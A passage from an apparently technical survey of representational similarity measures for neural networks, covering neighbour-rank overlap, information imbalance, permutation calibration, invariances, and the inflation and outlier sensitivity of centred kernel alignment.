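Every item has 100 companions in its cluster. At k = 10, its nearest neighbours in A and in B are two independently chosen sets of ten companions. These sets share one item on average, so the overlap is 0.1. The nearest neighbour in A is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in B, so its average rank is 50.5 and the imbalance is 2 × 50.5 / 1,010 = 0.1.

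An overlap of 0.1 and an imbalance of 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.90 on the common scale, so the first indicates weak agreement and the second strong agreement. Both are correct, because they measure agreement at different levels of detail. Half the imbalance is the nearest neighbour's average position as a fraction of the whole dataset, so here the neighbour is on average about 5% of the way down the ranking. That is excellent if the question is whether the two spaces sort items into the same broad groups. The overlap at k = 10 is low because it depends on whether the neighbour lands in the top 1%, and the two spaces share no structure within the clusters that would place it there.

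The overlap is k/100 for any k up to 100, so it rises from 0.01 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 100 on the same data. If n were ten times larger, with a hundred such clusters instead of ten, the overlap at k = 10 would stay at 0.1 but the imbalance would fall to 0.01. It is therefore hard to interpret an overlap without knowing k and n, or an imbalance without some idea of how large the natural groups are.

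Neither the overlap nor the imbalance depends on how the clusters are arranged. Both are 0.1 whether A and B place the ten clusters in the same layout or in unrelated ones, while TSI is about 0.95 for the same layout and about 0.59 for unrelated ones.

### The plane of the two imbalances

Because the imbalance has a direction, every pair of spaces has two scores. Glielmo and colleagues plot Δ(A → B) and Δ(B → A) on the two axes of what they call an information imbalance plane. They distinguish four relations between spaces and illustrate them with two sets of normally distributed points. The first set has coordinates x, y and z, and its spread along z is a tenth of its spread along x or y. The second has a fourth coordinate, w, and the same spread in every direction.

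| Δ(A → B) | Δ(B → A) | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Equivalent | (x, y, z) and (x, y), since z hardly varies |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Independent | x and y |
| Near 0 | Much higher | A contains B | (x, y, z) and x |
| In between | About the same | Partly shared | (x, y, z) and (y, z, w), in four dimensions |

A score of 0 in one direction does not establish that two representations are equivalent. *Physically-Relevant Information Learning in High-Dimensional Time-Derivatives Spaces* (2026) interprets Δ(A → B) = 0 as "equivalent information", but the parabola is a counterexample because its imbalance is near 0 in one direction and about 2/3 in the other.

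When one space contains another, the imbalance from the smaller to the larger need not be 1, because the smaller space usually predicts some of the larger one. Suppose A has two independent coordinates, each spread evenly round a circle so that there are no edges, and B has only one of them. An item's nearest neighbour in B has almost the same value on that coordinate but could be anywhere on the other. On average, π/12 of the data (about 26%) is closer to the item in A than this neighbour is, which gives an imbalance from B to A of about 0.52. The imbalance from A to B would reach 0 with unlimited data, but with 1,000 items it is about 0.04 because the nearest neighbour in two dimensions is still some distance away.

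Real data seldom give scores close to 0 or 1 in both directions. Glielmo and colleagues compared nations' Covid-19 policies in a given week with their epidemics two weeks later. With nearly all the policy measures included, the imbalance from policies to epidemic was about 0.28, so the closest match in policy ranked on average 14% of the way down the list ordered by similarity of epidemic. The imbalance in the other direction stayed much higher, which suggests that nations with similar epidemics had responded in quite different ways.

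Umar and colleagues used the plane to compare trained image classifiers with networks whose hidden weights they left random. With correct training labels, the two imbalances were about equal, and both shrank towards 0 as the network and the training set grew. With random labels, the largest networks moved off the diagonal, and their representations predicted the random features less well than the random features predicted them.

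A point near (0, 0) shows that two representations agree about neighbours, which is different from showing that they are any good. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials of the kind that most of the materials models had trained on, the weaker models scattered towards (1, 1). On large molecules unlike that training data, almost every pair moved close to (0, 0) even though the models predicted energies badly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models shared the same incomplete information. (They also find that pairs drift towards (1, 1) when one uses more neighbours. With their 50,000 structures, the rise in the minimum score explains little of this, since it is only 0.02 at k = 1,000.)

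### How much information a low imbalance guarantees

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, here in units called nats. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric and covers near and distant items alike. Del Tatto and colleagues define a restricted version that counts only pairs of items that are close in A. In the limit of vanishing distance, it measures how much the distribution of B-distances for these pairs differs from the distribution for all pairs. If we write it as I(A → B), the imbalance has an approximate lower bound:

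$$\Delta(A \to B) \gtrsim 2\,e^{-I(A \to B)-1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(A \to B) \gtrsim \ln\frac{2}{\Delta(A \to B)} - 1$$

The bound follows from the maximum entropy a distribution of positive numbers can have for a given mean. For an item and a partner that nearly coincides with it in A, let c be the fraction of the data that is closer to the item in B than the partner is. The imbalance is twice the mean of c, and the restricted information is minus the entropy of c. Among all distributions of positive numbers with mean m, the exponential has the largest entropy, 1 + ln m. Setting m to half the imbalance gives the bound.

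An imbalance of 0.1 therefore implies at least about 2 nats of restricted information, and an imbalance of 0.5 implies at least about 0.39. This lower bound reaches zero at an imbalance of 2/e, or about 0.74, so a higher imbalance is compatible with no restricted information but does not prove that there is none. For example, if half the neighbours ranked near the top in B and half near the bottom, the average rank would be at chance even though the ranks were far from random.

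The bound is loose near independence because an exponential distribution has a tail beyond 1, where c cannot go. Umar and colleagues calculated it for the two correlated normal variables described earlier, where the restricted information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ². The gap closes as the correlation rises:

| Correlation | Restricted information (nats) | Lower bound on the imbalance | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
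| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 1.47 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Umar and colleagues also derive a formula for a signal with added noise. With 100 dimensions and noise as strong as the signal, it gives 9.7 nats and a lower bound of about 0.00005, far below 0.002, the lowest possible score with 1,000 items. The theory applies to pairs of items that almost coincide in A, but among 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, an item's nearest neighbour is far away. Umar and colleagues leave open how the bound behaves in high dimensions, so for hidden layers with thousands of units, the imbalance is at best a rough measure of information.

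### Permutation calibration

Knowing the average score of unrelated spaces does not settle whether a particular score could be luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* handles this with a procedure that works for any similarity measure, including those with no simple formula for the chance level:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, compute the score again, and repeat this K times.
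3. Pool the K shuffled scores with s, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. This is the critical value τ.
4. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and the measure's maximum stays where it is:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

The paper uses 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, so τ is the 191st lowest of 201 scores. If the two representations are unrelated, the true pairing is one more random pairing, and its score has at most a 10 in 201 chance of being among the ten above τ. A positive calibrated score is therefore significant at the 5% level, and its size measures how strong the similarity is.

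For the information imbalance, where low scores mean agreement, one can calibrate 1 − Δ instead, separately for each direction.

After calibration, a score of 0 means that the similarity is no higher than chance could plausibly produce. This threshold is slightly stricter than the average chance level: in the ten-cluster example, the critical value for the overlap is about 0.012, and the average is 0.0099. The calibrated overlap is 0.09, and the calibrated imbalance, expressed as a similarity, is about 0.90. Calibration sets the zero point but does not make values comparable across measures. The paper therefore compares trends within each measure, and finds that calibration removes much of the reported rise in CKA with model capability but little of the rise in neighbour overlap.

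Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest score will tend to be high even if the networks have nothing in common. Calibrating each pair separately does not fix this, since about 51 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

The remedy is to calibrate the maximum itself in the same way, by recomputing the scores for all layer pairs after each shuffle and recording the highest. These maxima determine the critical value, and the rescaling is unchanged. Every layer of the shuffled network must receive the same shuffle. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores rise and fall together, and separate shuffles would destroy this dependence and usually make the critical value too high. In a test on random data with between 2 and 128 layers per network, the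 maximum raw CKA score and the maximum of separately calibrated scores both rose with the number of layers, while the maximum calibrated as a whole stayed level.

The result depends on α, because a stricter level raises τ and lowers every calibrated score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore also reports a p-value, which is the share of pooled scores at least as high as s. The guarantee also assumes that, without a real relationship, all pairings of inputs are equally likely. This assumption fails if the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each video, and the shuffle then has to take the groups into account.

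Shuffling breaks every connection between the paired inputs, including trivial ones. Acevedo and colleagues dropped the last two tokens of each sentence before comparing translations because these were always punctuation (a full stop, sometimes with a closing quotation mark). If they had kept these tokens, the two languages' representations could have been similar just because both marked which sentences ended a line of dialogue, and calibrating against a shuffle would not have distinguished this from similarity in meaning.

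## Which changes to a representation leave the score unchanged

Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change how its inputs are arranged relative to one another, so these changes usually shouldn't affect a similarity score. They don't affect neighbour ranks based on straight-line distance.

Multiply every vector by a number α other than zero, rotate or reflect the space with an orthogonal matrix Q (one for which QQᵀ is the identity), and add the same vector c to every item. The squared distance between items i and j becomes

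$$\lVert (\alpha x_i Q + c) - (\alpha x_j Q + c)\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 (x_i - x_j)\,QQ^\top (x_i - x_j)^\top = \alpha^2 \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

Shifting or rotating a representation leaves the distances between items unchanged, and rescaling it by α multiplies every distance by |α|. None of these changes affects which of two items is closer to a third, so every neighbour rank stays the same. The ranks are computed separately for each network, so the score stays the same even if the two networks are shifted, rotated and rescaled differently. Umar and colleagues point out that rotations and rescalings leave the information imbalance unchanged, and Soares and colleagues prove that all three changes leave the Triplet and Quadruplet Similarity Indices unchanged.

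Researchers want these invariances because the changes usually have no effect on what a network can do. The next layer can undo a rotation or a rescaling with its weights, and a shift with its biases.

Rotating one set of vectors can harm search in models that place images and captions in one shared space, because these models find the caption for an image by comparing the two vectors directly. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, rotated only the caption vectors of such a model. Agreement about the 50 nearest neighbours did not change, but the share of items whose partner came first in a search fell by 47.2 percentage points. The share fell just as far when they paired images and captions at random.

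### Distortions that keep the order of distances

The last step of the proof requires only that the order of the distances stay the same, and uniform scaling is one change that preserves it. Soares and colleagues prove that their two indices stay the same when any strictly increasing function is applied to the distances. Measures that compare distances from one item at a time stay the same even when each item's distances go through a different increasing function, as *From Plato to Aristotle* shows for neighbour overlap.

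Training can produce such distortions. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses two idealised contrastive learners, which are networks trained to place matching items close together and other items far apart. The two learn the same relation from unlimited data but with different training objectives. If two items are at squared distance D in the first network, their squared distance in the second is

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

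where t is a setting of the first objective called the temperature. With t = 0.5, distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 become 0.67, 1.12 and 1.34. The neighbour ranks agree perfectly, whereas CKA stays below 1. (The paper also reports that trained networks outside the theory's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.)

How much a representation can be distorted in this way depends on n and d. Soares and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleindessner and von Luxburg that, under suitable conditions, the order of the distances fixes a representation up to shifts, rotations and uniform scaling as the number of items grows. With many items in a few dimensions, almost no other change preserves that order. More distortion is possible with a thousand items in a layer of several thousand units. If no item lies in the flat subspace through the others, every distance can be changed slightly and independently,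 and some set of points will still have the new distances. Small enough changes leave all the ranks the same. The extra invariance is therefore greatest when there are more dimensions than items.

### Why stretching should change the score

The next layer can undo any invertible linear map of the representation X, not only a rotation. Suppose the layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, biases β and a fixed non-linear function σ. Replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W gives the same output for any invertible A. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity index should therefore give X and XA the same score. Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons why it should not.

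By the theorem described earlier, an index that is unchanged by every invertible linear map gives all representations of rank n the same score when d is at least n. To prove this, let X and Y be any two n-by-d matrices of rank n. Add d − n suitable rows to each, so that they become invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y for the original rows. Centring lowers the rank to at most n − 1, so with centred data the same problem arises once d reaches n − 1. For example, a shift and an invertible linear map can turn any triangle in a plane into any other, so with three items in a plane, a fully invariant index would give any two networks a perfect score.

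The other reasons against ignoring stretching apply for any number of inputs. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes how training proceeds. Networks trained from different random seeds also develop similar large principal components, which mostly determine the distances between items. An index that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

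If rotations, reflections and stretches along single axes all leave an index unchanged, then so does every invertible linear map. Each such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation or reflection.

Kornblith and colleagues tested this on ten image classifiers that shared a design but started from different random seeds. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network and checked whether it was the corresponding one. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while methods based on canonical correlation found it between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. They also tested Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using 75,804 tokens. When they compared the vectors just after the attention and feed-forward steps, one version of canonical correlation scored 95.3% and linear CKA scored 86.0%. Full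 linear invariance evidently need not do much harm when there are many inputs.

Stretching some directions more than others can change neighbour ranks. The point (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2) is, but tripling the first coordinate moves it to (3, 0) and makes (0, 2) the closer point. Any factor below 2 would have kept the order, because (0, 2) was twice as far away. More generally, if a linear map stretches some directions by up to r times as much as others, an item keeps its k nearest neighbours when the next item is more than r times as far away as the kth. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves a version of this for squared distances and notes that the margin at k = 10 is typically just a few per cent. The guarantee therefore covers only mild stretching, although many neighbours may survive stronger stretching.

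Whether a score should count every such difference is debatable. The same paper studies linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through two linear maps. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the random starting weights determine how strongly the first map stretches the data. Two runs on the same data therefore end up with different distances. More data does not remove this difference, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does. Without weight decay, a neighbour score for two runs partly measures the effect of their random starting weights.

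### Cosine distance and shifts

The proof for shifts relied on straight-line distance. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin, so shifting the data can change the ranks.

Adding the same vector to every point can reorder an item's neighbours when they are ranked by angle, but not when they are ranked by straight-line distance. For example, the item (1, 0) is about 6° from (10, 1) and 45° from (1, 1), so (10, 1) is nearer by angle. Adding (0, 10) to all three points gives (1, 10), (10, 11) and (1, 11). The angles become about 37° and 0.5°, so the second candidate is now nearer. The straight-line distances remain about 9.1 and 1, so the second candidate is still nearer by that measure.

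A large offset hides differences along its direction. Here the offset points upwards, so after the shift the angles depend almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. If all of a layer's vectors share a large common component, cosine ranks will mostly reflect differences perpendicular to it.

The exception affects many published scores, including those of Huh and colleagues and those in *Back into Plato's Cave*, which all come from vectors rescaled to length 1. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) uses cosine similarity directly to compare representations of 16,384 astronomical objects from two sky surveys. These scores depend on where the origin lies unless one first subtracts each unit's average. In the example, subtracting the averages makes (1, 1) the nearer candidate with or without the offset. The subtraction has to come before the rescaling because the rescaled vectors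 already depend on the origin.

In exchange, cosine ranks, unlike straight-line ranks, stay the same when each item's vector is multiplied by its own positive factor, because the angles between vectors don't change. This is useful if vector length is irrelevant to the comparison, but it ignores relevant information if length matters.

Clipping feature values before the comparison can also weaken the invariance to rotation, because clipping each unit's value separately makes the result depend on the axes. Huh and colleagues clip values above the 95th percentile because a few units in Transformers have extreme activations, and *Back into Plato's Cave* also clamps its features. With a limit of 1, the point (1.4, 0) becomes (1, 0), but if it is first rotated by 45°, it lies at about (0.99, 0.99) and is not clipped. Renumbering the units still leaves the score unchanged.

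### How far a few items can move a score

The changes so far apply to the whole representation. We can also ask how much a score can change when only a few items move, perhaps because of corrupted inputs.

For the Triplet Similarity Index, Soares and colleagues prove a limit that holds wherever the items go. Moving m of the n items can affect only the triplets that contain one of them. The share of triplets with no moved item is

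$$c = \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)(n-m-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)}$$

so the index can change by at most 1 − c. With 20 of 1,000 items moved, this is 0.059. A single item can change the index by no more than 3/n, or 0.003 here. The same counting argument with four items gives a limit of 0.078 for the Quadruplet Similarity Index when 20 items move. These limits hold for any way of measuring distance, including the raw inner products that made neighbour overlap collapse in the experiment described earlier. In that experiment, the triplet index stayed close to the lowest value the bound allows, about 0.94, while CKA fell almost to zero.

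Mutual kNN overlap held up well in the same experiment when it used straight-line distance, but Soares and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. A constructed example shows how the overlap can fail in high dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 items in 1,000 dimensions, with every coordinate independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Two items are typically about √2000, or 45, apart, but each is only about √1000, or 32, from the centre. If ten of the items are moved close to the centre, they become the ten nearest neighbours of all the other items, and the overlap with the original representation at k = 10 drops from 1 to about 0.01, its chance level. The same move can change the triplet index by at most 0.03.

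The information imbalance is even more sensitive here. Moving one item to the centre makes it the nearest neighbour of all the others, although its original rank among their neighbours was arbitrary. The imbalance from the altered representation to the original therefore rises to about 1. In the other direction it is only about 0.004, compared with a minimum of 0.002, because nearly every item's original nearest neighbour has moved from rank 1 to rank 2. Averaging over several neighbours would reduce the effect.

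Linear CKA stays at about 0.99 when the ten items move to the centre. The more robust measure therefore depends on where the stray items end up. Items far from the rest distort CKA most, while items at the centre most distort measures based on the nearest few neighbours. Central items cause this problem only when the effective dimension is high. In a plane crowded with 1,000 items, an item at the centre would be a close neighbour of only the few around it.

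### The invariances of linear CKA

Linear CKA is the cosine between two centred matrices of inner products. Shifts don't change it because centring removes them, and rotations don't change it because they preserve inner products. Scaling every vector in a representation by α multiplies its matrix by α², which has no effect on the cosine. Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA partly because it ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not arbitrary linear maps. Rescaling vectors to length 1 before centring removes CKA's invariance to shifts, and rescaling has the same effect on neighbour ranks.

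| Change to one representation | Ranks by straight-line distance | Ranks by cosine, data not centred | Linear CKA | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Same | Can change | Same | Same |
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Uniform scaling | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretching along one axis | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Separate rescaling of each item's vector | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
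| Distortion that keeps the order of straight-line distances | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Euclidean-distance ranks and linear CKA differ only in the last row of the table. If linear CKA is exactly 1, all distances in one space are proportional to those in the other, so the neighbour ranks also match. Matching ranks do not guarantee a CKA of 1, because distances can have the same order without being proportional.

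Neighbour-rank similarity and CKA are both unchanged by shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, so these invariances cannot explain why neighbour ranks might do better in high dimensions. Any advantage would have to come from how the two scores behave with noisy data and too few inputs, or from neighbour ranks' tolerance of distortions that preserve the order of distances. That tolerance helps only if the sizes of the distances do not matter.

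## Centred kernel alignment and its errors when dimensions outnumber samples

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to tell representations apart even when a layer has more units than there are inputs, which canonical correlation cannot do. But CKA scores can still mislead. Two unrelated wide layers can score close to 1, a few inputs can determine the result, and real agreement can barely raise the score. These errors have different causes, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

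### Two forms of the same formula

Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks for the same n inputs, with each unit's average already subtracted. XXᵀ contains the inner products among the inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ contains those in the second. Linear CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F \,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

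The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as a single vector.

Comparing units instead of inputs gives the same score, because the sum on top equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

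Each entry of XᵀY is n − 1 times the covariance between a unit of the first network and a unit of the second. In this form, CKA is the sum of the squared covariances between the two networks' units, relative to the covariances within each network. This form is faster to compute when there are more inputs than units.

For the cat, dog, car and lorry in the first section, the numerator of the second formula is 415.3 and the two sizes in the denominator are 15.4 and 39.0, so the CKA is 415.3 / (15.4 × 39.0) = 0.69.

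### Why unrelated representations can score close to 1

A CKA of 0.69 sounds like substantial agreement, but four pictures are very few. There are 24 ways to pair A's pictures with B's, and their average CKA is 0.47. By calculation, the average over all pairings is always exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat d_X\,\hat d_Y}}{n-1}$$

where the two d's are the participation ratios measured on the n inputs at hand (1.65 and 1.20 for the pictures). The chance level of CKA therefore depends on how many dimensions the data fill in relation to the number of inputs.

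The errors come from the diagonals of the two matrices, which hold each input's inner product with itself, or its squared length. Suppose two unrelated networks each have d independent, normally distributed units with a variance of 1. An input's inner product with itself is then about d, while its inner product with another input is typically about √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.

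On top of the first formula, the n diagonal products are each about d², and the products off the diagonal cancel on average. Underneath, each matrix has a squared size of about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from everything else. The result is

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations have a centred kernel alignment of about 0.09 at 100 dimensions, 0.50 at 1,000 and 0.88 at 7,168. These scores arise entirely because every input resembles itself in both networks, as it would in any two networks.

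If the networks have different widths, the chance level is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+n/d_X\right)\left(1+n/d_Y\right)}}$$

as *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* notes. The problem is older than the use of CKA on neural networks. Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* cites a nearly identical formula that Smilde and colleagues derived for it. For that paper's random data, the formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71 as one matrix widens from 10 to 250,000 columns. The score cannot go much higher because the other matrix keeps 1,024 columns, as many as there are inputs.

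Real layers do not have the same variance in every direction. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, an input's squared length is about Σλ, and its squared inner product with another input averages Σλ². Working through the same steps gives the same formula with the effective dimension in place of d. These are calculated values for two unrelated representations with equal effective dimensions:

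| Effective dimension | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 54 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 7,168 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The second row corresponds to the earlier example of a 7,000-unit layer whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 1,000 inputs, its chance level is about 0.05, far below the 0.88 calculated from its number of units. Inflation in trained networks can therefore be much milder than in random data of the same width, though it still tends to grow with width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared vision models from the same family on 1,024 images and found that the score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

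The same paper proves two results about width. The first concerns the covariances between units of two unrelated networks. With unit variances and independent units within each network, each covariance is zero on average, but its estimate from n inputs has an average square of 1/(n − 1). There are $d_X d_Y$ such covariances, so their squares add up to

$$\frac{d_X\,d_Y}{n-1}$$

on average. With 1,000 units in each network and 1,001 inputs, a typical covariance is only about 0.03, but the million squares add up to 1,000. The paper describes the resulting chance level as growing in proportion to d/n. That holds while d is well below n. In wider layers the sizes underneath grow too, so the score levels off towards 1.

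The second result shows that real similarity does not prevent inflation. Each unit in the two networks combines a shared signal with noise of its own, in proportions that give a true CKA of ρ². If the number of inputs stays fixed and the layers get wider, the measured CKA tends to 1 whatever ρ is. For layers of finite width, the calculation above extends to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}} \approx c + (1-c)\,\rho^2, \qquad c = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

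Inflation therefore also compresses the differences between pairs of networks. With 7,168 such units and 1,000 inputs, a pair with a true CKA of 0.25 scores 0.91 and a pair with a true CKA of 0.50 scores 0.94, a gap that a researcher could easily dismiss. In this model, subtracting c from the score and dividing by 1 − c recovers the true value, which helps explain why permutation calibration corrects this error.

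Replacing the inner products with a nonlinear kernel does not remove the inflation, so linearity is not its cause. The usual alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, turns the distance between two inputs into a similarity:

$$k(x_i,x_j) = e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers often set it as a fraction of the median distance. An input's similarity with itself is always 1. With 1,000 inputs in 1,000 independent dimensions of equal variance, all distances between inputs are nearly the same. If σ is the median distance, the similarity between any two different inputs is close to 0.61. Centring removes most of this shared value, but the diagonal entries remain larger than the rest. By calculation, two unrelated representations then score about 0.63, compared with 0.50 for linear CKA. If σ is a fifth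 of the median distance, the similarity between different inputs is about four millionths. Both similarity matrices are then close to the identity matrix, so any two representations score close to 1.

The amount of data needed also depends on the kernel. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilised by about 10,000 images, but the RBF version with the narrowest width needed 30,000.

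### Removing the diagonal

If the diagonal causes the inflation, an obvious repair is to leave it out. Song and colleagues published an estimator that does this while also handling the centring correctly. Let K and L be the two matrices of inner products or kernel values, with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The estimator replaces the top of the CKA formula with

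$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top KL\,\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms handle the centring without reintroducing products that involve an input's similarity to itself. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by the square root of H(K, K) times H(L, L). It is zero on average for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

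The debiased CKA for the four pictures is 0.90, higher than the ordinary score. But a third of the 24 possible pairings give the same score, another third give −0.06 and the rest give −0.83. The average is zero, so the correction has removed the bias, but with four inputs the score is nearly all noise.

The noise shrinks as the number of inputs, n, grows. Debiased scores for unrelated Gaussian representations vary around zero with a calculated standard deviation of about √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs, even with 7,168 dimensions of equal variance. Having more dimensions than inputs is therefore not in itself a reason to avoid debiased CKA.

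*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* found that debiased CKA stayed at zero throughout the simulation with up to 250,000 columns. The paper then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain scans of people looking at 720 of the same images. Ordinary CKA scored the correct pairing of images and brain responses only slightly higher than a shuffled one. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled responses and small but positive for the correct pairing. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble the classifiers' early layers and later areas resemble later layers. Magnetic recordings of brain activity showed no such agreement after debiasing, although ordinary CKA had given them high scores too.

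Debiasing also makes it possible to compute CKA in batches. The simplest way to compute CKA requires holding the activations for a whole dataset in memory, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) avoids this with an estimator whose matrices have zero diagonals. Averaging H over batches before taking the ratio adds no systematic error to H, whereas averaging ordinary CKA scores would keep the strong inflation in each small batch's score.

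Some bias remains in the final score because a ratio of unbiased estimates, such as H, is usually biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. With many inputs, the remaining bias matters far less than the bias from the diagonal. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found close agreement between debiased and permutation-calibrated CKA on simulated data with 1,024 inputs.

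### When a few inputs or directions decide the score

More inputs and a better estimator do not protect CKA from a few extreme values. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one part of a representation moves away from the rest. They start with two identical copies and, in one of them, move a group of inputs a distance c in a single direction. Let p be the share of inputs that stay put and m the average of their vectors, measured from the centre of the original data. As c grows, the CKA between the copies tends to

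$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

As the gap between the groups grows, it comes to account for nearly all the variance in the altered copy. The inner products then depend on little besides which group each input belongs to, and CKA measures how strongly the original separated those groups. If only one input is moved, and its length in the original was ordinary, CKA approaches about √d_eff/n, which is 0.001 with 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100. This is also the CKA expected by chance between the original and a representation whose effective dimension is 1.

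They tested this on 10,000 random points in a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and 10,000 in a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away. They then moved the second cube up to 50 units in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2, as did RBF CKA with a kernel width of at least half the median distance. The formula above gives a limit of about 0.11 for linear CKA.

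By calculation, a shift of 10 is enough to lower linear CKA to about 0.2, though it is less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube. After that shift, the direction between the cubes holds about 23% of the variance, and the rest is spread thinly over all the other directions. Because CKA depends on squared eigenvalues, this one direction accounts for about 99% of their sum. A high effective dimension thus makes CKA more sensitive to such a shift, because no other direction has a comparably large eigenvalue.

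Davari and colleagues say that the move preserves the local geometry, but this is true only within each cube, because the cubes start close together relative to typical distances in this space. By calculation, about a third of a point's ten nearest neighbours are initially in the other cube, so mutual kNN overlap would also fall, to about 0.7, and then stay there however much farther the cube moved.

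RBF CKA with a width of one fifth of the median distance did not change after the move. At that width in 1,000 dimensions, the kernel matrix for the original data is almost zero off the diagonal, and unrelated points would give a nearly identical matrix, so the unchanged score is probably not a sign of robustness.

Davari and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained network. They took the representations of 10,000 training images from the last hidden layer of a nine-layer image classifier and found flat boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class directly away from the boundaries, so that the same linear classifier worked on both versions. CKA between the versions fell almost to zero. Moving the representation of a single image could also lower CKA, but only if it was moved very far.

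Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change its own table of CKA scores between layers while keeping its outputs the same. Making all the layers look similar according to CKA lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.5%. They could also make the table form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot. In a network whose layers had been made to look similar, they found that the representations of a set of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. Such networks are artificial, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications.

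Dominant inputs can also raise the score if both representations share them. Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, traced the high CKA between later layers of large networks to a few inputs with similar characteristics. If the same inputs lie far from the mean in both layers, the layers can arrange all the other inputs differently and still score close to 1.

Debiasing does not solve this problem, because moving a group of inputs changes their inner products with every other input, and these are off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix.

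### Why real agreement can barely register

CKA can also be too low, even with plenty of inputs and no outliers. The reason is easiest to see in a formula that Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, use to split the score into contributions from pairs of directions:

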